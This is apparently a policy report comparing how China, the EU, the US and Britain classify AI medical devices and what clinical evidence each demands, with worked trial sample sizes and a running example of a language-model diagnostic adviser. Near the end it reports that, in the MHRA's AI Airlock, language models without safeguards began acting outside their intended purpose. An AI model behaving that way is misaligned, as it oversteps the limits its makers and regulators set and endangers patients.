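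Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products, as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. Makers have to work towards the 2027 date unless that amendment is in force.

The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through device law. Makers would not have to comply with two overlapping laws, but patients' protection would depend on how much of the AI Act the Commission carried over. The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11 and put some software in lower risk classes.

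### The three American classes

In the United States, a device's class depends on the controls needed to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. For Class I, general requirements such as company registration and quality rules are enough. Class II adds special controls for each type of product, such as particular tests or warnings on the label. Class III is for devices that these controls can't make safe enough, especially those that support life or could cause serious injury.

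In the United States, a new type of device automatically starts in Class III, whatever its risk. China treats immature algorithms similarly, but the American maker can seek a lower class before it sells the device. In a procedure called De Novo, it can argue that general or special controls are enough, and the FDA can then place the device in Class I or II. Later makers of similar devices can use the same classification.

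In 2018 the FDA used this procedure to put IDx-DR in Class II. The program examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist interpreting them. Comparable Chinese programs are Class III even though a doctor confirms the result. The FDA can also lower the class of an established type of product. In January 2020 it moved several kinds of image software from Class III to Class II, including programs that mark suspected breast cancer on mammograms.

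### The class of the sample product

The sample product is new and recommends both diagnoses and drugs, so if it counts as a device in China, it is Class III.

| Version | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads notes and report conclusions only | No class, since it falls outside the 2021 definition | IIb or III | No class if it meets the four exclusion criteria; otherwise probably II |
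| Also reads laboratory values | III if officials rule that it is a device | IIb or III | Same as above |
| Also reads the CT image | III | IIb or III | Probably II |

In China, the basic version needs no device review, but if the maker adds the CT image, the whole product moves straight to Class III and the NMPA has to review it. To register it as Class II with the provincial regulator instead, the maker would have to remove the advice. The product could still measure the shadow in the man's lung and chart his blood results, but it would no longer suggest tuberculosis to a doctor who hadn't thought of it.

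In Europe, the class depends on how the maker and the notified body describe the product's role. The man may have lung cancer, and other patients in a county hospital will have strokes and sepsis, so at least some of the conditions are critical. The product is Class III if it diagnoses them and Class IIb if it only guides the doctor's next steps, such as ordering the sputum test. The maker might claim that the list only informs the doctor, which would make the product Class IIa, but that is hard to reconcile with a product that ranks the diseases and names an antibiotic. All three classes require assessment by a notified body and make the product high-risk under the AI Act.

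The American entries are less certain, because no existing device type covers a language model that diagnoses any disease. If the product needs FDA review, it starts in Class III. To get it into a lower class, the maker would have to persuade the FDA that special controls could manage the risk of wrong answers across all diseases. That would be much easier for a version limited to chest complaints.

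### Assistive labels and grading by risk

Critics argue that strict classes encourage makers to describe their products as merely assistive. This criticism applies more to Europe than to China. In Europe, describing the same output as "informing" instead of "diagnosing" can lower a product for critical patients from class III to class IIa. In China, the label alone gains a maker little, as the pneumonia program shows. Makers gain more there by removing the advice or avoiding device data altogether.

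Notified bodies can look at how doctors use a product's output to judge whether it only informs the doctor. If a busy doctor accepts the first diagnosis on the list nine times out of ten, the product does more than inform. The body could reasonably require a maker that wants the lower class to show that doctors still reach their own conclusions when the software is wrong.

The stronger complaint about the Chinese system is that it largely ignores how much harm an error could do. APACMed gives the example of software that lets patients and doctors review past blood sugar readings and isn't meant to guide treatment. The United States puts it in Class I, and Japan, South Korea and Canada don't regulate it as a device. In China, if it counts as a device, it must be at least Class II. Singapore has four classes, from A, the lowest, to D. It puts a program that predicts migraine triggers in A and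 a sound therapy for tinnitus in B.

APACMed wants China to adopt the international forum's grid and to allow Class I for software that informs decisions about non-critical conditions or guides care for non-serious ones. The association represents device makers, who would save money if their products were in lower classes, but its examples are sound. A full NMPA review of a migraine predictor takes reviewers' time away from cancer detection software. The NMPA's 2025 draft nevertheless kept software out of Class I.

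Grading by harm alone also has a weakness, because it doesn't account for how well a program's error rate is known. Suppose two programs look for the same cancer. Large studies show that one misses 5 tumours in 100, while the other is new and might miss anywhere from 2 to 30. Rule 11 puts both in the same class because a missed tumour does equal harm. The Chinese maturity test separates them, and the new program deserves closer review.

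China could keep the maturity test but apply Class III only to immature software for serious or critical conditions, and Class II to the rest. This would help the makers of the acne program and the migraine predictor without relaxing the review of new cancer software. 陈 and 王 also propose a different approach for specific uses with lower risk. The sample product would not benefit from such a change, because it covers every disease in the hospital, including the deadliest. Its maker could get a lower class only by limiting the product to minor conditions and making it refuse questions about anything else.

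## What China requires before an AI device is sold

The maker of a Class III device has to convince CMDE's reviewers before it can sell the product. For AI software, the reviewers use the 2022 guideline, which covers development from the first statement of the product's purpose through data collection, training and testing to clinical evaluation. That guideline has to fit every kind of AI device, so there are also guidelines for specific types. One of them, *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则* (2024), applies the general rules to software that finds lung nodules on CT scans.

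A nodule detector is about the easiest kind of medical AI to test, because it looks for one type of object in one type of image, and radiologists can usually agree whether the object is there. The CT variant of the sample product would go through the same process but would claim to do much more. In China, the version that reads only notes and report conclusions does not have to go through this process.

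### Purpose and risks

The maker first states what the product is for. For a nodule detector, this includes the type of scan, the smallest nodule the maker claims the software can find, the patients it suits (for example, adults at outpatient clinics and health check-ups), the doctors who may use it, and when they use it, such as before they read the scan themselves. Finding nodules smaller than 4 mm is a special claim that the maker must declare in both the application and the instructions for use.

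The maker then lists what could go wrong. It rates each hazard for severity and likelihood on five-point scales, describes how it has reduced the risk, and rates the hazard again. The nodule guideline's examples include missed nodules, false alarms, and an untrained user who relies on the output to make a diagnosis. Nodule detectors are in the highest software safety level, C, so the maker must normally submit a plan for training users.

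The sample product's list of hazards would be far longer. The product could recommend a drug the patient is allergic to, suggest an adult dose for a child, or cite a guideline that doesn't exist. To rate how likely each hazard is, the maker would have to measure how often the model makes that mistake, which would take a separate test for almost every line in the table.

### Collecting and labelling the data

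The scans for a nodule detector must come from all the main regions of China, and the maker may not pick scans to improve its results. The maker removes information that identifies patients, discards unusable scans, and records how many it discarded and why.

Doctors then mark the nodules. Other doctors review the marks, and an arbitrator settles disagreements. A draft inspection guide from Beijing's regulator would stop anyone from holding more than one of these three roles. 郝, 王 and 李 (2023) explain in *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第3部分: 数据标注通用要求》解析*, a commentary on China's labelling standard, that labelling determines the accuracy of the *reference standard*, the set of answers that testers treat as correct. If the doctors overlook a faint nodule, the test records a false alarm when the software finds it and no error when the software misses it too.

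The maker also has to state what the labels are based on, such as doctors' opinions, later scans, laboratory examination of tissue or the output of another device. Radiologists can determine from a scan whether a nodule is present but not whether it is cancer, so two experts who agree that a nodule looks malignant may both be wrong.

The maker divides the labelled scans into a training set, a tuning set for adjusting the software's settings, and a test set, and proves that no scan appears in more than one. Under the 2019 review points, the training set should be balanced so that it includes enough of the rarer types, while the tuning and test sets should resemble real patients. The maker can enlarge the training set with rotated or rescaled copies of scans, but should generally not do this to the test set, because copies make it look bigger without adding patients.

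A maker that builds on another company's language model would have serious trouble meeting these rules. If a nodule detector starts from a pre-trained network, the maker must explain how that network's training data were put together and how the network performed in tests. A hospital software company can't easily do this for a language model it rents, because the supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret. The company also can't prove that its test cases were absent from those data if some of the cases came from published case reports.

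### Training and testing the algorithm

To show that it had enough training data, the maker trains the software on more and more scans and plots its performance each time. The curve should rise and then level off. If it is still rising at the end, more scans would probably have improved the product.

The maker must also justify on clinical grounds the factory setting it chooses for the software. This setting determines the balance between missed nodules and false alarms.

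Testers need a rule for deciding whether the software has found a nodule. Suppose a doctor draws a box around a nodule, the software draws its own, and each covers 100 square millimetres. If the boxes share 60 square millimetres, they cover 140 together, so the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The software has found the nodule if the required overlap is 40%, but at 50% the same output counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The maker therefore has to declare the rule and the threshold along with the results.

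The maker reports results separately by nodule size and density, because a good average can hide poor results on the hardest cases. If the software finds 95% of 80 large nodules but only half of 20 small ones, it still finds 86% overall. The suggested size bands are 4–5, 5–8, 8–10 and 10–30 mm. The maker also checks whether performance varies with the patient's age and sex, the make of scanner, the radiation dose and the thickness of the image slices. Every figure needs a confidence interval. The maker compares results across the three data sets as well, because a sharp drop from the training set to the test set suggests that the software has learned its training scans too closely.

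If the software performs poorly in a group, the maker must explain why and state a limit on its use in the instructions. The instructions also summarise the training, the tests and the clinical trial, including the trial results for each nodule size. Doctors must confirm every result, and the original AI output should be kept so that errors can be traced.

A maker can also test its software on an independent database. Under the 2019 review points, the database must stay closed, hold far more cases than any one test uses, and have some of its cases replaced regularly. These rules keep companies from tuning their products to the test, which is also why public collections of scans don't qualify. In June 2025, the NMPA promised to improve its requirements for using these databases to test AI devices.

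### Three ways to supply clinical evidence

Clinical evaluation has to cover the product in medical use, because tests on stored scans measure only the algorithm. The maker can run a trial, compare its product with a similar one, or claim an exemption if the product is on the NMPA's list of exempt devices.

Zhang and Yan recorded which route each of China's 154 approved AI devices had taken by June 2025:

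| Route | Class III | Class II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 116 | 2 | 118 |
| Comparison with a similar product | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Exemption | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| Total | 123 | 31 | 154 |

A Class III maker will therefore probably have to run a trial. For decision support, the comparison route, which looks cheaper, is open under the 2019 review points only with trial data from a product whose core algorithm is substantially equivalent. A newcomer rarely knows in detail how a competitor's algorithm works, and even two networks with the same design can make different mistakes if they were trained on different scans. This is probably why only five Class III products took the comparison route.

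The figures show only how many products took each route. They don't show how large the trials were, how well the products did in them, or how many applications failed.

### How a diagnostic trial is built

The preferred design tests the software against the reference standard or an approved product of the same kind. The maker only has to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that its product is not worse by more than a set margin. If the approved product finds 90% of cases and the margin is five percentage points, the new product passes when the data rule out a sensitivity below 85%. The maker has to justify the margin clinically, because a wide margin could let a much worse product pass.

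Sometimes there is no similar product and the reference standard can't be obtained. For example, doctors can't ethically take lung tissue from every healthy person in a trial. The maker can then compare doctors who use the software with doctors who don't, and has to show that doctors perform better with it. Because doctors vary in skill, these trials often have many doctors each read many cases. In a crossover trial, every doctor reads the same cases with and without the software.

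The 2019 review points give an example of software whose main benefit is saving time. Its crossover trial must show that doctors read faster with the software, while their sensitivity and specificity stay within the margin.

Testing the software alone and testing doctors who use it can lead to opposite conclusions. A very accurate program doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it, and a mediocre one can do harm if they trust it too much. Only a trial with doctors would reveal this.

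The usual main endpoints are sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The hospitals that run the trial must not be the main sources of the training data, and they should be as numerous and as widely spread across the country as possible. This is to check that the software works outside the places where it was trained. The review points also recommend that an independent party evaluate the results. For software in the highest safety level, a study of old records normally can't replace the trial, although it can help in planning the trial or cover rare kinds of patient who would take too long to recruit. Foreign makers have to address differences in population, disease patterns and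 medical practice, and may need a new trial in China.

For the CT variant of the sample product, establishing the reference standard alone would be a large undertaking. A laboratory may need weeks to grow tuberculosis bacteria from the sputum of the man with the three-week cough. Confirming or excluding cancer may take a tissue sample, and doctors might accept pneumonia as the diagnosis only after the shadow has cleared on a later scan. The trial might therefore be unable to score the software's answer for months.

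### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose a maker believes its software has a sensitivity of 90% and wants to show that it is above a target of 85%. It accepts a 5% error rate, counting errors in both directions, and wants an 80% chance of success if the true figure really is 90%. That chance is the trial's *power*. By the normal approximation, the number of sick patients it needs is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

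Here p₀ is the target sensitivity, 0.85, and p₁ is the expected sensitivity, 0.90. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% error rate and the 80% power. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × 0.357, or 0.700, and the second is 0.84 × 0.3, or 0.252. They add up to 0.952, which squared is about 0.906. Dividing that by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives just over 362, so the trial needs 363 sick patients.

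The software would then have to find at least 322 of the 363, or 88.7%. This is above the 85% target because the trial has to rule out a lucky result.

If the maker only had to beat a target of 80%, it would need 108 sick patients instead of 363, so reviewers should look hard at how it chose the target.

The maker also has to find these patients. If it enrols everyone who comes to a clinic, the total depends on how common the disease is:

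| Share of enrolled people who have the disease | People to enrol for 363 sick patients |
|---|---|
| 50% | 726 |
| 10% | 3,630 |
| 1% | 36,300 |
| 0.1% | 363,000 |

These are averages, so a careful maker would enrol somewhat more patients. The maker can also save money by adding patients whose disease doctors have already confirmed. But these patients often have more obvious disease than the people who come to a clinic, which can make the software look more sensitive than it is.

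If a product for ten diseases has an 80% chance of passing for each one, and the results are independent, its chance of passing for all ten is only about 11%. To raise that to 80%, the maker would need about 680 patients with each disease, or 6,800 altogether.

### Review, inspection and faster routes

CMDE checks the file before the technical review begins. Under the inspection rules for Class II and III applications, inspectors also visit the maker to check that its development records are genuine and match what it submitted. If the maker has paid another company to develop the product, the inspection covers that company too. Where necessary, inspectors can also visit firms that supply products or services for the development work. For a medical product built on a rented language model, these could include the model's supplier.

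The software has to stay the same as the version the reviewers saw. Any function that lets it keep learning from new patients must be switched off or used only for research, unless the NMPA has separately approved it, according to the law firm Fangda in Chambers.

China's special review for innovative devices gives makers quicker handling and closer contact with reviewers. To enter, a maker needs a finished prototype with traceable research data, a new technical mechanism with significant clinical value, and rights to the core patent in China (Han, Ceross and colleagues, 2024, *Data-Driven Analysis of AI in Medical Device Software in China*). Meeting these conditions does not replace clinical evidence.

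In 2025 the NMPA received 457 applications for innovation review and accepted 104, according to GMT8 Press' *National Medical Products Administration* (2026). It approved 76 innovative devices of all kinds that year, according to 环球网's *国家药监局:2025年获批上市创新医疗器械76个 同比增长17%*. Of the 123 Class III AI devices that Zhang and Yan found, 100 went through the ordinary process, 19 through innovation review, two through priority review and two through an emergency procedure.

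The NMPA's *优先审批高端医疗器械目录*, published in December 2025, gives priority to eight types of advanced device, including implanted brain-computer interfaces and very powerful MRI scanners. It does not currently include AI software that advises on diagnosis or treatment, so makers of such software would need other grounds for priority.

### What China has approved so far

Approvals grew from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, with another 20 in the first half of 2025. All the devices approved in the first two years were Class III, but Class II products made up 35% of those approved in early 2025. At least 143 of the 154 approved devices use deep learning. CT is the most common source of data, followed by X-rays (18 devices) and MRI (12). Only one device uses sleep recordings.

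Other counts differ from Zhang and Yan's because they use different search methods or include different products. Han and colleagues found only 43 AI devices in August 2024 using an automated keyword search of the NMPA's database of device codes, although Zhang and Yan's yearly figures add up to 89 by the end of 2023. The NMPA's own figure, more than 110 by October 2025, covers only Class III standalone software based on deep learning, while Zhang and Yan's total also includes Class II products and software built into machines.

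None of these counts includes a language model that advises doctors in text. 经济参考报 lists several AI products that received Class III certificates in the first half of 2026, and the diagnostic ones work from images of cervical cells, the stomach and chromosomes, and from nuclear medicine scans of the chest. According to the public record up to July 2026, China had not registered a language model as a clinical adviser, though a later approval is possible.

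A company's certificates cover only the products named on them, though company announcements can give a different impression. Shukun holds 19 Class III certificates and has built more than 100 applications on its own medical large model. Its AI "digital doctor" is reportedly working "with a licence" at two hospitals, but the newspaper doesn't identify the licence. The one Shukun certificate the newspaper describes is for software that looks for breast lesions on ultrasound.

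The closest product is United Imaging Intelligence's chest CT program, which is based on a large model and was in innovation review in July 2026. Because it covers several diseases, its maker has to supply evidence for more than one target. But it is much easier to test than a text adviser. The maker can give it a fixed list of diseases and have it report whether each is present, perhaps with a mark on the image. Testers can then calculate sensitivity and specificity for each disease, as they would for separate programs, regardless of the model's size.

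A scanner produces much the same image whoever operates it, but an AI adviser that works from text depends on how a doctor describes the patient. One doctor may write "cough, three weeks", and another "chronic cough, smoker, weight loss". A trial of the sample product would therefore partly test how well the participating hospitals take notes.

### Evidence rules for large models

A 2025 Chinese government call for projects, *2025年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, invites companies to develop diagnostic tools that use large models and AI agents in fields from digestive disease to cancer. The products should work on a principle new to China or fundamentally improve on existing ones, and they should be safe and effective enough for clinical use. The call does not specify how a company should show that a large model meets these criteria.

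The NMPA promised in June 2025 to work on review guidance for multi-disease and large-model products. Ten months later, CMDE's work plan listed the main documents as still to be written. Cisema's *CMDE Unveils 2026–2027 Roadmap for Medical Device Registration Guidelines* (2026) describes plans to revise the 2022 guideline and write two new clinical evaluation guidelines, one for AI diagnostic devices and one for AI that chooses among several categories. The second might specify how many patients a multi-disease product needs for each disease. The large-model rules that 经济参考报 mentioned in July 2026 may cover some of this, but the newspaper described no evidence requirements.

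China's first national standard for AI medical devices, GB/T 47941.1-2026, only defines terms and gives no guidance on how large a trial should be. It was released on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 August 2027, according to Cisema's *China Releases First National Standard for Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices*. It is recommended, not mandatory. Its five areas closely match the five chapters of a 2022 industry standard, which has 158 terms, as *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第1部分: 术语》解析* explains. Shared definitions help makers, test laboratories and reviewers mean the same thing by terms such as "robustness". A later part on pre-trained models would matter more to makers of language models.

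### Why nodule endpoints don't fit free-text advice

A trial endpoint needs a question fixed in advance, an agreed answer and a rule for matching the software's output to that answer. A trial of a nodule detector has all three, but there is no single correct text to compare the sample product's advice with. Suppose the product advises the doctor to start the man with the cough on an antibiotic, test his sputum for tuberculosis, and repeat the scan in six weeks if he hasn't improved. A panel of lung specialists might accept the first two recommendations and disagree about the third, because six weeks is a long wait if he has cancer.

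If the panel marked each recommendation separately, an answer with nine sensible recommendations and one fatal dose would score 90%. The panel could give extra weight to dangerous errors, but then the result would depend heavily on the weights. Omissions are even harder to score. Testers can count missed nodules because they know how many a scan contains, but they have no complete list of what good advice should mention.

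The maker could avoid most of this by narrowing the product. If the product could only choose among ten chest diseases, an ordinary trial would work. But the product would then be much less useful to a county hospital, which wants help with whatever conditions its patients have.

The better option is a trial that compares doctors with and without the software. The 2019 review points already allow this design where there is no similar product and the reference standard is hard to obtain. It suits free-text advice well, because the doctor turns the advice into a decision that a panel can judge. It also measures what the doctor finally does, which is what matters to the patient. Its weakness is that an average can hide rare but serious errors. In a trial of 2,000 patients, the software might improve decisions for 100 people with common illnesses and lead doctors to miss meningitis in five. The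 overall result would be a clear success, and five cases would be too few to show reliably that the software caused the errors.

A language model with a blind spot would repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. A good doctor also often notices when a case is beyond them and refers the patient. These differences support requiring a separate trial of a model for each disease, although makers can fairly object that doctors are examined on only a sample of cases and then licensed to treat almost anything.

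As a compromise between a trial for every disease and a single average, CMDE could require full-sized samples for the diseases where a missed diagnosis does the most harm and let the maker pool the rest. If it chose 20 such diseases, a maker would need 7,260 sick patients, or 363 for each disease, before any allowance for having to pass on all 20. That is expensive but possible, whereas 300 diseases would take 108,900 patients. Under this compromise, the sample product would need separate results for tuberculosis and lung cancer, while a simple chest infection could share a figure with other minor illnesses.

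## What the United States, Europe, Britain and South Korea require before sale

In China, 116 of the 123 Class III AI devices approved by mid-2025 had gone through a clinical trial. American makers usually submit much less clinical evidence. In a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 24% had no clinical performance study, according to the journal article *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*. Only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning they enrolled new patients instead of using old records, and 2% were randomised trials.

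Risk classes explain part of the gap, since the United States puts many programs in Class II that China would put in Class III. Much of the rest comes from the American practice of clearing a new device by comparing it with an old one.

### The three American routes

Most makers of Class II devices use the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the device law. The maker names a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ only if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and tests show that the new device is as safe as the predicate and works as well. Makers of software that reads scans often run these tests on stored images. The consultancy Innolitics counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, 84 of them through 510(k)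 (*Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, 2026).

The other two were new types of device and went through De Novo. A maker without a predicate usually needs clinical data. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye program that the FDA put in Class II in 2018, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The program identified about 87% of those with more than mild damage and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of the others. A De Novo device can then serve as a predicate, so later makers benefit from the first maker's evidence.

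Full approval, called premarket approval, is for Class III devices. The maker has to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, which nearly always includes clinical trials. None of the 86 devices went through premarket approval.

The weakness of the equivalence route is that matching a poorly tested predicate proves little. At a November 2024 meeting of FDA advisers, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego asked the agency to consider whether 510(k) was adequate for AI algorithms, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a finding that devices without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. Those devices may also differ from validated ones in other ways, so the figure doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

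### An insulin app cleared without a trial

In June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first software device that uses language models to talk to patients (McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026)). The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the plan, including the type of insulin, the maximum dose, the blood sugar target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app replies with an instruction calculated from the plan.

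The FDA had cleared the app in December 2025 as equivalent to the d-Nav System, an older insulin program for the same kind of patient. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". The company instead supplied software documentation and usability studies, in which patients and health professionals showed they could carry out the critical tasks without dangerous mistakes. The summary doesn't report the number of participants or any error rates, and it doesn't mention a language model. Oddly, the FDA filed the app under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function.

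The lack of a trial makes more sense given the app's design. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, explains that UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and ordinary software, following a fixed protocol, to calculate the dose. The clearance is therefore weak evidence that a language model can give good medical advice. The conversation can still lead to a wrong dose. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the model records 180, the software will use the wrong number in its calculation.

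Sources disagree on the number of American language-model devices. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement unless one counts only the part that sets the dose. The FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't settle such questions, although the agency has said it will explore ways to tag products built on large models (AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). Two programs that draft chest X-ray reports, from Cognita and Aidoc, have the FDA's "breakthrough" designation (Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*; AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*). The designation gives a maker closer contact with reviewers but not permission to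 sell.

### What the FDA's advisers asked for

By November 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices, none of them generative. That month, it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence makers of generative devices should provide.

According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the panel said a diagnostic device should generally come with its sensitivity and specificity, and with results for different populations and places of care. It also recommended measures that older software seldom needed, such as how often the device produces made-up information, how serious its errors are and whether it gives the same answer twice. The panel said makers should also test unusual cases and submit a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

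The members recognised that a maker who builds on another company's model may struggle to supply all this. They thought the monitoring plan mattered more when the FDA knew less about the underlying model. This is practical, but it lets a maker promise to collect data later in place of facts that its supplier already has and won't share.

Nina Kottler, a speaker from the company Radiology Partners, gave the most concrete figures. Expert radiologists had reviewed 3,000 reports for which AI wrote the conclusions, and 4.8% of the conclusions contained an error that could affect the patient's care. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate fell to either 1% or 0.5% (the minutes give both figures). Either figure supports keeping a doctor in charge, but a county doctor who has rarely seen tuberculosis is much less able to check the sample product's list than a radiologist is to check a draft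 against the scan.

In November 2025 the committee discussed a hypothetical prescription app in which a language model acts as therapist to adults with major depression. The members wanted trials to measure clinical endpoints, including patients' own reports, and to enroll participants who resembled real patients (FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025)). They wanted the analysis to account for missed cases and harm. They also doubted that people on a waiting list made a good comparison group. Patients who get any attention may feel better than patients who are still waiting, so almost any app could look effective in such a trial.

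The FDA then asked about versions that patients could buy without a prescription and that would diagnose depression themselves. The members were more comfortable with the app treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe ones. They called for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, and suggested that the maker might have to show that the app worked as well alone as with a human involved. For children, they thought large, well-controlled trials were critical.

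Less than seven weeks later, the FDA cleared UpDoc without a trial. This is compatible with the panel's position, because UpDoc's patients follow a plan that a doctor has set, while the panel was discussing software that would choose the treatment.

### The withdrawn guidance and the 2026 discussion paper

On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its December 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (McCarty, *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, 2026). The guidance had adopted principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum that European regulators still use. The law firm Akin saw the withdrawal as part of a shift toward lighter regulation of digital health (*FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, 2026). The blogger techinhsr complained that the agency had not asked for public comment or offered a replacement (*FDA Asked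 the Question It Already Answered*).

Makers lost a common outline for the clinical part of an application just as products that are much harder to evaluate were arriving. The law did not change, nor did the tests for equivalence, De Novo and full approval. Guidance doesn't bind makers.

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is the closest thing to a successor. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. The comment period closed on 19 October.

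The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. In examples from the paper given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to judge the answer.

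The FDA then proposes testing a device somewhat as doctors are tested. The maker would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on a large set of cases. These would check, for example, whether it spots emergencies, stays within its purpose, calculates doses correctly and gives stable answers when someone rewords a question. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as an error.

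The next step would be some form of *clinical confirmation*. The least demanding form uses old patient records. In *shadow deployment*, the software runs on current patients, but the people treating them don't see its answers. Makers could also test the software with trained actors, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA says some devices may not need a prospective study.

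Where no single answer is correct, the maker could compare the device with the consensus of a clinical panel or with "a median clinician in practice". This would help with the sample product, whose advice has no single correct answer. But the maker would have to choose which kind of clinician to use, because a median doctor in a county hospital and a median lung specialist would treat the man with the three-week cough differently.

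In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the law firm Covington lists many open questions, including how much evidence each level of risk would require and how the two scales relate to the three device classes. Lenz argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the new vocabulary largely restates the verification and validation that makers already do. She is right about the test cases, which are software testing under another name. The comparison with a median clinician is a more substantial change, because equivalence review compares one device with another.

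### Europe's three-part clinical evaluation

European regulators kept the approach that the FDA dropped. Under the Medical Device Coordination Group's 2020 guidance, makers of medical software have to answer three questions.

The first is whether there is a *valid clinical association*, meaning that the software's output relates to the disease. For the man with the cough, the maker would cite studies linking a long cough and a shadow in the upper lung to tuberculosis. It can often do this from published research, without studying new patients.

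*Technical performance* is whether the software reliably produces the intended output from its input. The sample product has to read "three weeks" correctly, distinguish milligrams from micrograms, and produce much the same list when given the same record twice.

*Clinical performance* is whether the output is useful and correct for the patients the product is meant for. Measures of it include sensitivity and specificity. The maker can demonstrate it with a new study or existing data, provided they fit the product's purpose.

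The scheme works well for a program with one output. A nodule detector, for example, has one association to prove, and radiologists proved it long ago. The sample product adds a new association whenever it connects a set of symptoms with a disease, so its maker can't list them all in advance. The maker could instead restrict the model to answering from approved guidelines, then cite those guidelines as evidence of the association.

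Prof. Valmed, a tool that helps doctors make clinical decisions, uses a ChatGPT model to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature. In 2025 it became the first language model with European certification as a medical device, in Class IIb. The certificate shows only that the product met the legal requirements, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* mentions a recent study in which it did not outperform its competitors.

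In the European Union, a notified body decides whether to certify a device. Most of these bodies are private, such as Germany's TÜV SÜD, and national authorities designate and monitor them. The body examines the technical file and the clinical evaluation and audits the maker's quality system before issuing a certificate, which lasts up to five years. It then inspects the maker at least once a year. The maker chooses and pays the body, so it could look for a lenient one, which is one reason the authorities audit the bodies.

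The evidence a maker needs depends heavily on the risk class. The maker of a Class III device normally has to run its own clinical investigation. It can rely on a competitor's data only if a contract gives it full access to the competitor's technical file, which few competitors would grant. A Class IIb maker has more freedom to use existing data. The public also learns less about Class IIb products, because European law requires a published summary of clinical performance only for Class III and implanted devices. An outsider can read that UpDoc had no clinical study, but may find no comparable document for Prof. Valmed.

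### Britain's test programme

Britain currently accepts devices with European certification. Its own regulations date from 2002 and follow the older European directives, which put much more software in Class I, the lowest-risk class, than the current European rules do. Britain's written rules are the lightest of the four systems, but its regulator, the MHRA, has also spent two years working with manufacturers on the problems of AI devices.

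Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a *regulatory sandbox* in which companies test products under its guidance. The pilot took 5 of 40 applicants, and 4 finished (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*). Staff first worked out where the rules didn't fit each product. The companies then tested the products in workshops, on data outside patient care or in hospitals. The products included a Philips program that writes the conclusion of a radiology report and SmartGuideline, which uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from national treatment guidelines.

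Seven developers took part in the second phase of the AI Airlock, and their work covered three regulatory problems (MHRA's *AI Airlock*). They included Tortus, Numan and an NHS England team with a language-model tool. The NHS England team wanted to find out how developers could improve such tools quickly without putting patients at risk (Templeman-Coleman, 2026, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*).

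Language models without safeguards began to do things outside their intended purpose, which is the most important finding for the sample product. The MHRA's recommendations include new guidance on intended purpose and on update plans that the regulator approves in advance (MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026)).

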